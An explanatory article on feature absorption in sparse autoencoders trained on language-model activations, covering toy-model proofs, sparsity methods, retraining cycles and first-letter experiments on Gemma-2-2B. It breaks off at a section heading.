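# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and what happens to it when the autoencoder is retrained over several cycles

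## Sparse autoencoders, feature absorption and repeated training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. An SAE breaks one such list into a few units from a dictionary of thousands or millions, then rebuilds the list from those units. Ideally, each unit stands for one concept that a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code, and the active units together give a readable summary of what the model is representing at that moment.

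Feature absorption is a fault in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A unit that appears to stand for a general concept fails to fire on some instances of it because a more specific unit fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the fault in *A is for Absorption* and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

Some procedures train the SAE repeatedly, either on the same model or on a model that is itself changing. Absorption can occur again in each round, and it isn't obvious whether the resulting gaps would widen from round to round, come back at about the same size, or close.

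### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons in a network usually don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so we can infer very little about the input from knowing that the neuron is active. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

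A likely cause is superposition, the subject of an earlier Anthropic paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), *Toy Models of Superposition*. The idea rests on the assumption that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A space with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three directions at 120 degrees to one another. If only one of the three features is present at a time, the direction of the activation vector still identifies it. Individual neurons no longer do, because at least one of them takes part in all three features. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows this kind of compression in small networks when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input. The drawback is interference, in which overlapping directions pick up some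 of each other's signal.

Bricken and colleagues spent a long time trying to train language models without superposition before giving up, and a small calculation of theirs shows why. In it, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty but has to split its probability equally among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The neuron that responds to two contexts therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. The practical approach is to leave the model as it is and search for feature directions after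 training.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

The search assumes that an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, with most of the weights at zero. There are more directions than neurons, so the problem has more unknowns than equations and is solvable only because the weights are sparse. Finding the exact answer is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it handles very large datasets and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model's own simple layers could never access.

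An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a vector $f$ with one entry for each unit of the dictionary, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries to zero. The simplest example is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The units of the dictionary are called latents. Anthropic's papers call them "features", but the concept of absorption depends on distinguishing latents from features. A feature is a concept the model itself represents, while a latent is a part of the SAE that may or may not match a feature.

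Each latent has two weight vectors. The dot product of its encoder row and the activation, plus a bias, determines when the latent fires and how strongly. Its decoder column is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The two vectors need not match, so a latent whose decoder column is exactly the "mammal" direction can still fire on only some mammals.

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

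$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \;\lambda\, \underbrace{S(f)}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

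The loss has no term for concepts because researchers have no list of a model's true features to train against. They instead use accuracy and sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, and this proxy can fail badly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent. Such an SAE would be useless for understanding the model. Absorption is a milder case of the same mismatch between the loss and interpretability.

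### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty is the oldest of the three in SAE work on language models. It sets $S(f)$ to the sum of the latents' activation values. This sum falls smoothly as activations shrink, which gives training a gradient to follow. A count of active latents would give none, because it jumps from one whole number to the next. But the penalty pushes every activation toward zero, even those that should be large, which makes reconstructions less accurate. It can also be halved without changing the output, by halving the activations and doubling the decoder columns. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding decoder columns at length one, and Templeton and colleagues by multiplying each activation by the length of its column inside the penalty.

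TopK drops the L1 penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero, a rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied it to language models at large scale, training an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. With TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error. The main loss is reconstruction error alone, though most implementations add a small auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

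A fixed $k$ allows every token the same number of active latents, however much content the token has. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. With the paper's batch size of 4,096 and $k = 32$, the SAE keeps the 131,072 largest values in the batch, regardless of how many belong to each token. In the paper's tests, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide limit so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains. Bussmann and colleagues estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest surviving activation from each of many batches, and the SAE sets any value below it to zero.

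L1, TopK and BatchTopK encourage absorption in similar ways. All three favor an SAE that covers a token with one latent where two would be more natural. Under L1, every active latent adds to the loss. Under TopK and BatchTopK, every active latent takes a slot that another could have used to reduce the error.

### Splitting and absorption

Many concepts form hierarchies. Chanin and colleagues call two features parent and child when the child never occurs without the parent. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, gives the example of "mammal" as the parent and "pig" as the child. Pigs are one of many kinds of mammal.

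An SAE that matched the model's features would have one latent for "mammal" and one for "pig", and both would fire on the word "pig". SAEs commonly depart from this in two ways.

Feature splitting divides the parent among several latents that together still cover it. The mammal latent, for example, might split into one for farm mammals and one for wild mammals. Splitting is common in larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues, "starts with L" split into one latent for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. They regard such splits as mostly harmless. The resulting latents are easy to identify, and anyone who wants the general concept can combine them.

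After absorption, the autoencoder still has a latent that appears to represent mammals, but that latent does not fire on "pig". Only the pig latent fires, and its decoder column now contains both the mammal and pig directions. The reconstruction is the same as before but uses one active latent instead of two. This reduction is absorption's only advantage in training, and Chanin and colleagues prove that it lowers the loss for a simple hierarchy.

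| | Latents that fire on "pig" | Latents that fire on "horse" | How to find every mammal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | mammal, pig | mammal | read the mammal latent |
| Splitting | farm mammal | farm mammal | read the farm and wild latents together |
| Absorption | pig (carrying the mammal direction) | mammal | read the mammal latent and know to add the pig latent |

The last cell of the table shows the problem. Someone who labels the second latent "pig" has no reason to suspect that it also represents "mammal". No rule determines which children an SAE will absorb, so the mammal latent learns "mammal" with an arbitrary list of exceptions, which could be pigs and bats in one SAE and whales in the next.

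Papers differ slightly in what they mean by "absorption". *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the collapse of a parent and its children into one shared direction, so that "apple", "banana" and "pear" lose their separate latents to "fruit". Most of the SAE literature follows Chanin and colleagues, who use the term for cases where the child latent survives but the parent latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should.

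### Precision and recall of a latent

Two standard measures from classification make the damage countable. Suppose a latent is supposed to detect a concept, and someone has labelled every token in a text according to whether the concept is present. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{tokens where it fires and the concept is present}}{\text{all tokens where it fires}},$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{tokens where it fires and the concept is present}}{\text{all tokens where the concept is present}}.$$

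Suppose a text has 1,000 mammal words, 50 of which are "pig". The mammal latent fires on the other 950 and, by mistake, on 10 words for reptiles. Its precision is 950 out of 960, or about 99%, and its recall is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.

Absorption is easy to miss because it lowers a latent's recall but not its precision. Researchers usually work out what a latent means by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. For the mammal latent, almost all of these passages are correctly about mammals such as horses and dogs, and a reader does not notice that pigs never appear. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade whether a latent's concept was present where the latent fired, but wrote that they had more difficulty measuring how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. As a basic check, they confirmed that their Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on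 the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. This is some evidence that the bridge latent fires reliably, but it does not test the millions of other latents.

(Gao and colleagues also report precision and recall, but of something else: how well a simple text pattern predicts when a latent fires. A latent with a large hole can score well on that, if the pattern has the same hole.)

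Low recall alone does not prove absorption. The latent may have split, a threshold may be cutting off its weak activations, or the researcher may have labeled it too broadly. Absorption also requires that another latent supply the parent feature's direction in the cases the first one misses, and absorption metrics are meant to test for this.

A latent's failures to fire matter most when someone wants to use it as a detector. Chanin and colleagues give bias and deceptive behaviour as examples of concepts that a latent needs to track fully. A "deception" latent with 99% precision and unknown recall would raise few false alarms, but its not firing would be weak evidence that deception was absent.

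### Training the SAE again

Researchers have ordinary reasons to train an SAE more than once. Latents differ between training runs and sparsity levels, so the labels for one SAE's latents do not carry over to the next SAE. Developers also keep fine-tuning their models, and an SAE trained on an earlier version may describe the current one poorly. A cycle consists of training an SAE, using its latents, and training it again.

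A series of retraining cycles is a sharpening loop if the features found in one cycle help to select or strengthen what the next cycle learns. The phrase has no settled meaning in the literature, and "sharpening" alone already means something else. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses it for self-training that shifts a language model toward answers it already scores highly. In one version, the model generates many answers to each question, a program keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and further training on the kept answers concentrates the model's probability on them. This method doesn't involve an SAE. One could be refitted to the changing model after each round, but the two ideas have no closer connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* also describes features as looking "sharper" with more training data, but that is an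 impression of how interpretable they were and has little to do with either idea.

Repeated training takes three forms, which differ in what changes between cycles.

In the simplest form of repeated training, the language model stays fixed and only the SAE is retrained. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, ran seven such cycles on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. After each cycle, they selected the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions and carried those latents' encoder rows into the next. Since the model's activations are the same every time, any change in absorption must come from the SAE's random starting weights, its training settings, or whatever the researchers carried over. A series of restarts that carries nothing over is the baseline for judging a sharpening loop.

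In other cases, the model changes for reasons unrelated to the SAE, and the SAE is retrained to match. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take an SAE trained on a model before fine-tuning and fine-tune the SAE as well to see which features moved. They present the work as preliminary. A drop in a latent's recall is harder to interpret here, because absorption may have increased, or the model may now represent the concept differently, so that the latent's old label no longer fits.

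The loop is complete when people use an SAE's latents to change the model or its training data, train a new SAE on the resulting model, and then use the new latents for the next change. Two examples cover only the first step. Templeton and colleagues held their Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A LessWrong post, *Interpretable Fine Tuning Research Update*, proposes fine-tuning a model through small trained components that act on SAE latents, for instance by learning how much to scale each one. Only in the full loop can a latent's failure to fire on some inputs affect the model itself. For example, a team that selected training documents with the absorbed mammal latent would tend to leave out the ones about pigs.

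### Does the loss re-form or compound?

Suppose absorption costs a parent latent 20% of its cases the first time the SAE is trained. What should one expect after several cycles?

One possibility is that the latent misses a fifth of its cases after every cycle, so recall stays at 80% however many cycles are run. The other is that the loss compounds, with each cycle removing a fifth of the cases the latent still detected after the previous one. Recall after $n$ cycles would then be $0.8^n$, or about 51% after three.

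| Cycle | Recall if the loss re-forms | Recall if the loss compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% |
| 7 | 80% | 21% |

Both are hypotheses, and the 20% is only a round number. Neither covers the case in which recall rises, which might happen if the step between cycles favoured latents with good coverage.

If a new SAE is trained from new random weights on an unchanged model, absorption will probably form again. The model's activations on "pig" still contain the mammal direction, even though the old SAE's mammal latent failed to fire there. The new SAE is trained on the same data with the same loss, and nothing carries over from the old one. Its mammal latent may fire on "pig" but fail on "horse", so an individual latent's recall can change a lot between cycles while the average barely changes.

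Absorption compounds only if something carries the old hole in the parent latent into the new cycle. A retained encoder row could do this if it already fails to respond to pigs and new child latents then open further holes. Training data chosen by a faulty latent could do it too. Even then, compounding requires a steady supply of child concepts common enough to be absorbed. A parent with only a few of those would run out, so a constant 20% per cycle is probably too pessimistic over a long series.

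Martin-Linares and Ling write in their background section that latents affected by absorption can cover fewer cases "over time". Their example is a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once specialised latents for those emerge. This describes what may happen as specialised latents develop, but it does not show that absorption compounds across cycles, because they give no measurements across cycles to support it.

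The table shows that the two hypotheses predict the same number after one cycle, so a single before-and-after comparison of an SAE method cannot separate them. An experiment would need to use the same measure of absorption at two or more successive cycles. The SAEs would also need equal width and equal L0, because Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. If L0 drifts downward over the series, recall could fall from cycle to cycle without any compounding.

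## A toy model in which sparsity causes absorption

The true features of a real model are unknown, so when an SAE latent behaves oddly, it is hard to say what it should represent. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by training an SAE on synthetic activations, for which they chose the features and how often each one occurs. Because they knew the true features, they could see any mismatch between latents and features directly in the SAE's weights.

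### Four features and four latents

The toy data contain four features, $f_0$ to $f_3$. Each is a unit vector in a 50-dimensional space, orthogonal to the other three. Feature $f_0$ occurs in 25% of inputs, and each of the others occurs in 5%. Every feature has magnitude 1 when it occurs, and each input is the sum of the features present. The SAE has four latents and was trained on 100 million inputs with an L1 penalty coefficient of $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

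This task is about as easy as it can get, because fifty dimensions can hold four directions with no superposition, and the SAE has one latent for each feature. When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them, and each latent's encoder row and decoder column both matched the same feature.

Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, letting $f_1$ occur only when $f_0$ was also present. This makes $f_0$ the parent and $f_1$ the child. The child still occurred in 5% of all inputs, so it accompanied one in five occurrences of the parent. A new SAE trained on this data showed clear absorption between these two features, while its latents for $f_2$ and $f_3$ were still perfect.

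Since nothing else differed between the two runs, the hierarchy must have caused the fault. A shortage of latents or overlapping directions can't explain it. Other toy studies mostly have similar results. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) summarises them as finding that ordinary SAEs recover features under favourable conditions but fail through absorption or splitting when the features form a hierarchy.

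### Where the hole sits

The parent's latent has the correct decoder column, $f_0$. Its encoder row is the problem, because it comes out as roughly $f_0 - f_1$. Its dot products with the parent alone and with both features together are

$$(f_0 - f_1)\cdot f_0 = 1, \qquad (f_0 - f_1)\cdot(f_0 + f_1) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The latent fires normally when the parent occurs alone and does not fire when the child is also present. In the earlier example, the mammal latent has learned to subtract "pig".

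The child's latent has the opposite fault. Its encoder row is correct, so it fires exactly when $f_1$ is present, but its decoder column has become $f_0 + f_1$. It therefore adds the parent's direction to the reconstruction on exactly the inputs where the parent's latent fails to fire.

So absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ. The parent latent's decoder column matches $f_0$ perfectly, so checking that column alone would not reveal that the latent fails to fire on some inputs where $f_0$ is active.

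The exact weights can vary. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, constructs an absorbing pair by hand in which the parent's encoder row is again $f_0 - f_1$ and the child's is $f_0 + f_1$ with a bias of $-1$. The child's latent is $1 - 1 = 0$ when the parent appears alone and $2 - 1 = 1$ when both appear, so it too fires only when the child is present.

### What absorption saves

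The saving is easy to calculate if every decoder column has length one. SAE training often enforces this. For example, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* rescales the columns to length one at every training step.

The vector $f_0 + f_1$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. A latent that uses this vector scaled to length one needs an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to reconstruct an input that contains both features. Two separate latents would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2.

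| | One latent per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (20% of inputs) | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child (5% of inputs) | both latents at 1 | child latent at 1.41 |
| Mean L1 cost of the two latents | $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ | $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.271$ |
| Mean L0 of the two latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 80% |

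Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so only the L1 penalty separates them, and any positive L1 coefficient favours absorption. This holds even though absorption cuts the penalty by only about 10% and the coefficient in this experiment is tiny. Lowering the coefficient would weaken the preference for absorption in this toy model but wouldn't reverse it.

The parent occurs in 25% of inputs and its latent fires in 20%, so recall is 80%. If the child had accompanied half of the parent's occurrences, full absorption would have lowered recall to 50% and increased sparsity more.

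### The proof

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss falls as absorption increases. They describe a family of SAEs with a single number $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder rows $e$ and decoder columns $d$ of the two latents are

$$e_0 = f_0 - \delta f_1, \quad d_0 = f_0, \qquad e_1 = f_1, \quad d_1 = f_1 + \delta f_0.$$

When the parent occurs alone, its latent has activation 1, the child's latent has activation 0, and the reconstruction is $f_0$. When both occur, the parent's latent has activation $1 - \delta$ and the child's latent has activation 1. The reconstruction is then

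$$(1-\delta)f_0 + (f_1 + \delta f_0) = f_0 + f_1.$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly whatever the value of $\delta$. The sparsity cost does depend on it. Write $p_{11}$ for the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ for the probability that the parent occurs alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sp}} = p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{sp}}}{d\delta} = -p_{11}.$$

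With the toy model's rates, the loss falls linearly from 0.30 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.25 at $\delta = 1$, so gradient descent can move from the clean solution to the absorbed one without crossing a barrier.

The proof assumes that the features are orthogonal, have length one and always occur at magnitude 1, and that the child never occurs without the parent. It also assumes that the SAE has no biases, that its other latents already handle all the other features, and that the sparsity penalty is L1.

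The proof also lets the decoder columns grow, which is why its final sparsity penalty is 0.25 rather than the 0.271 in the table. The result doesn't depend on this assumption. If the child's column has length one, its latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total activation on a joint input is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

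A more serious limitation is that the proof compares only SAEs within this one family. It doesn't rule out a better solution outside the family, and it doesn't show that training leads to a solution inside it. The four-feature experiment gives some evidence that training can, since an SAE that started from random weights ended up close to $\delta = 1$.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues found the same absorption pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 term, trained on a slightly larger toy model with 12 orthogonal features. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of inputs. The SAE could use an average of two latents per input.

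These rates give an average of $1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features per input, slightly more than the two latents allowed. An SAE that absorbs the parent on joint inputs needs an average of only 1.90 latents, which is within the limit, so the benefit of absorption here is better reconstruction.

### Partial absorption

Real features probably vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's magnitude vary around 1, the parent's latent no longer turned off completely, which they call partial absorption.

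| Parent magnitude | Child magnitude | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent adds the child and parent directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't match a parent whose strength varies between inputs. If the decoder columns have length one, an activation of 1.27 that supplies 1.00 of the child must also supply about 0.78 of the parent. The parent's latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much, and the parent's latent switches off because its activation can't be negative.

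This arrangement is still cheaper than the clean one. The two activations on a full-strength joint input add up to 1.49 instead of 2.

When absorption is partial, recall depends on the threshold above which a latent counts as firing. At a threshold of zero, the parent's latent detects the first three inputs in the table and misses the last. At a threshold of 0.3, it misses every input that contains the child. An SAE with a built-in threshold, such as BatchTopK after training, could set the parent's weakened activations to zero, turning partial absorption into full absorption.

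Hierarchies in language may also have exceptions. In another run, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, and absorption was weaker. When both features occurred, the parent's latent fired at 0.67, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone, and the child's latent fired at 1.05.

Absorption now causes reconstruction error, which it didn't when the hierarchy was perfect. The child's decoder column contains some of the parent's direction, so when the child occurs alone, the reconstruction wrongly includes a parent component. Based on the reported activations, this component is about 0.3. Training has to balance the error on 5% of the child's occurrences against the lower sparsity penalty on the other 95%, so the outcome depends on the strength of the penalty.

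### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Since absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, an obvious remedy is a tied SAE, in which each latent's encoder row is the same vector as its decoder column.

This prevents both halves of the fault but still allows the clean solution. A parent latent that detects $f_0 - f_1$ would also have to write $f_0 - f_1$, making the reconstruction wrong. A child latent that writes $f_0 + f_1$ would also have to detect $f_0 + f_1$, so it would fire on inputs that contain only the parent, with an activation of about 0.71 if its column has length one.

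*Broken Latents*, a LessWrong post that follows up the absorption paper, reports that tying solved the four-feature case. Tying also helped when the SAE had eight latents for four independent features. An ordinary SAE learned an extra latent for the combination of two features that happened to occur together, although neither implied the other. The tied SAE learned the four features, and its spare latents died. It did equally well when the features included a parent with two children.

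The results were worse when the same researchers trained tied SAEs on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. They still found problematic patterns that looked like absorption or something close to it.

The researchers think the number of latents explains the difference, and a second set of toy experiments supports this. These used 20 orthogonal features and only five latents. When the features were independent, tied and untied SAEs both learned the five that contributed most to the reconstruction error. The researchers then made a minor feature that the SAE had not learned the parent of two of those five. In the tied SAE, each child's latent took on part of the parent's direction and a small negative component of the other child's direction.

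When the parent was instead the most important of the 20 features, no latent represented it alone. The SAE used two latents for mixtures of the parent and its two children, which freed a latent for a different feature.

These mixtures are closer to feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents blends correlated features together, than to absorption in the strict sense. *Feature Hedging* (2025) likewise finds that the same hierarchical features can produce either fault, depending on the SAE's width. *Broken Latents* argues that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features. If so, the toy result in favour of tying comes from a setting that doesn't match these SAEs. Tying may well still reduce absorption in a language model, but someone who measured only absorption could miss the hedging that replaced it.

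### A threshold for absorption

The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives no minimum sparsity penalty below which absorption stops lowering the loss. Zhang and colleagues derive such a minimum in HiPACE, but for absorption in the other sense, in which the parent's latent replaces the children's separate latents.

The toy data have a parent direction $v$ and $K$ children. Each child is the parent plus a component of its own, $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are orthogonal to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. An input is the sum of the $k$ active children. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent.

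An SAE could represent such an input in two simple ways. With one latent per child, reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is $\lambda k$. With a single latent for the parent, the penalty is only $\lambda$, but the SAE loses everything distinctive about the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \geq \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

When $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and about 0.31 with five. The children collapse into the parent more readily if they resemble one another or if several occur at once. With only one active child the formula has no finite value, because a single child latent adds no more to the sparsity penalty than a single parent latent and leaves no reconstruction error.

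That last case applies to the word "pig", which names one kind of mammal. Here $k = 1$, so the theorem never predicts a collapse, yet the four-feature model produces a hole. The two accounts also differ on what a good solution looks like. A child latent in HiPACE has the decoder column $v + \alpha r_i$, which includes the parent's direction, just as the absorbing latent $f_0 + f_1$ does. Zhang and colleagues count a dictionary of such latents as free of absorption, while Chanin and colleagues would take each one as a sign that the parent has been absorbed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their theorem doesn't predict the kind of absorption in which a latent skips some cases of its concept.

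They tested the threshold in three settings. The first was a numerical check on 30 combinations of $K$ and $\alpha^2$, with 20,000 samples for each. In every combination, the point at which the parent latent gave a lower loss on half of the samples was within about 5% of the prediction. This shows that the formula still works when the number of active children varies, but the support is limited because the check compares the losses of the same two strategies as the formula and doesn't involve training an SAE.

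In the second test, which involved training, TopK SAEs switched strategy within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 combinations. All four misses came from families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's distinctive components. The theorem doesn't cover such mixtures, which Zhang and colleagues analyse separately.

Zhang and colleagues ran the third test on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. They preregistered the prediction that families with a lower estimated threshold would more often share a single strongest latent, with a correlation of $-0.6$ or below. The correlation was $+0.41$, the opposite sign. They traced this mainly to family size, because words in a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance. The prediction also failed on the larger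 Pythia-410m, where the correlation was $+0.49$.

They then developed a different measure, which compares how closely the SAE's decoder columns match a family's parent direction with how closely they match its children. They chose its details on 50 families and fixed them before testing it on new ones. On the new families, the measure's correlation with the estimated threshold was $-0.605$ at layer 6 and $-0.914$ at layer 11, and both had the predicted sign. The effect didn't appear in families with randomly swapped children.

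Testing on fresh families makes this second result more credible than a measure fitted after the fact would normally be. It still covers only one small model, and it uses a different version of the measure at each of the two layers. It also concerns the geometry of the decoder, while the measure that failed was based on which latents fire, and firing determines a latent's recall. HiPACE therefore explains reasonably well when an SAE stops distinguishing between children, but does little to explain when a parent's latent will fail to fire on inputs where it should.

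### What the toy model implies for retraining

Chanin and colleagues trained each toy SAE only once, so any claim about repeated training is an inference from the model. In the simplest case, a restart, the absorbed solution still has a lower loss than the unabsorbed one and the gradient towards it is unchanged, so the parent's recall should return to about 80%.

An SAE warm-started from an absorbed SAE should stay absorbed, because moving $\delta$ back from 1 towards 0 would raise the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction.

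Starting from a clean SAE, such as one repaired by hand, would not prevent absorption under the ordinary loss. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is $-p_{11}$, which is nonzero, so even a perfect pair of latents would drift into absorption during the next cycle. Preventing this requires changing the loss or holding the weights in place. In the toy model, freezing the parent latent's encoder row at $f_0$ would be enough, because the latent would then have to fire whenever the parent feature was present.

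Another theoretical reason to expect absorption to persist is that training can get stuck. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study partial minima, points at which changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone (within the current firing pattern) can't reduce the loss. They prove that such points exist for a wide range of patterns in which a latent responds to several features. They also show that hierarchies make absorption-like patterns possible, such as an SAE with one latent for Border Collies and another for all the remaining dog breeds, and they connect these patterns to the partial minima.

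In the four-feature model, absorption gives a lower loss than the solution without it, so an SAE that escaped absorption would tend to return to it. If absorption were instead a point where training sometimes gets stuck at a higher loss than necessary, a restart or a random disturbance might get the SAE out.

The two explanations rest on different losses. Tang and colleagues analyse a loss that contains only reconstruction error, with sparsity coming from the activation function. Their approximation treats features as if they occurred one at a time, so it leaves out the joint inputs on which absorption lowers the loss in the four-feature model. A partial minimum also needn't be a local minimum, since changing the encoder and decoder together may still lower the loss.

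Tang and colleagues have some evidence that SAEs get stuck. They trained one with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and found that reinitialising dead latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss. But they didn't measure absorption in that experiment, and a lower loss could just as well come with more absorption. For an ordinary SAE and a strict hierarchy, the four-feature model is the better guide, because its absorbed solution has a lower loss and training reached it.

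The toy model fits one of the two hypotheses about recall over several cycles, that the loss re-forms at the same level. It is a poor test of the other because the parent feature has only one child feature to lose cases to.

A parent with more children could lose more recall. Suppose it had three children, each present in 5% of inputs, and no two ever occurred together. The argument applies to each child separately, so the parent's recall would be 80% with one child absorbed, 60% with two and 40% with all three. An SAE can absorb the parent into a child only if it has a latent for that child. If each cycle used a wider SAE that had a latent for one more child, recall would fall from cycle to cycle and the losses would seem to compound, even if every SAE were trained from scratch.

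## The first-letter experiments on Gemma 2

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word as their test concept, because its correct answers are known. Nobody disputes that "short" starts with S. Careful readers might disagree about whether a passage is deceptive, so a deception latent that didn't fire on it might be right.

Spelling also has the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption in the toy model. "Starts with S" is the parent, and "short" is one of its many children. Gemma-2-2B has to learn first letters as facts about words, because it receives a word like "short" as a single token, not as separate letters. It names first letters accurately for tokens of any length, although it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer.

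### Prompts, probes and SAEs

Each prompt lists a few words with their first letters and ends with a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model has to supply. The researchers recorded the activation at the new word's token in the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next. They used only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space, and kept 20% of them for testing.

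They then trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and outputs yes if the sum is large enough. The probes show how well a single direction in the model's activations can identify a letter, which sets a standard for the SAE's latents. Each probe's weights also estimate that direction, so the researchers could check which latents contain some of it.

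The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind that covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers used those with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents (16k and 65k), at a range of sparsity levels. Gemma Scope SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

The researchers also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on both models, and also TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption appeared in these SAEs too, so it isn't limited to Gemma or to JumpReLU, though they tested far fewer SAEs of the other types.

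To find the SAE's latent for "starts with S", they took the one whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For most letters, one or two latents had a much higher similarity than the rest. Picking the latent that worked best as a classifier gave nearly identical results, so a poor choice of latent probably doesn't explain the results below.

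### The word "short"

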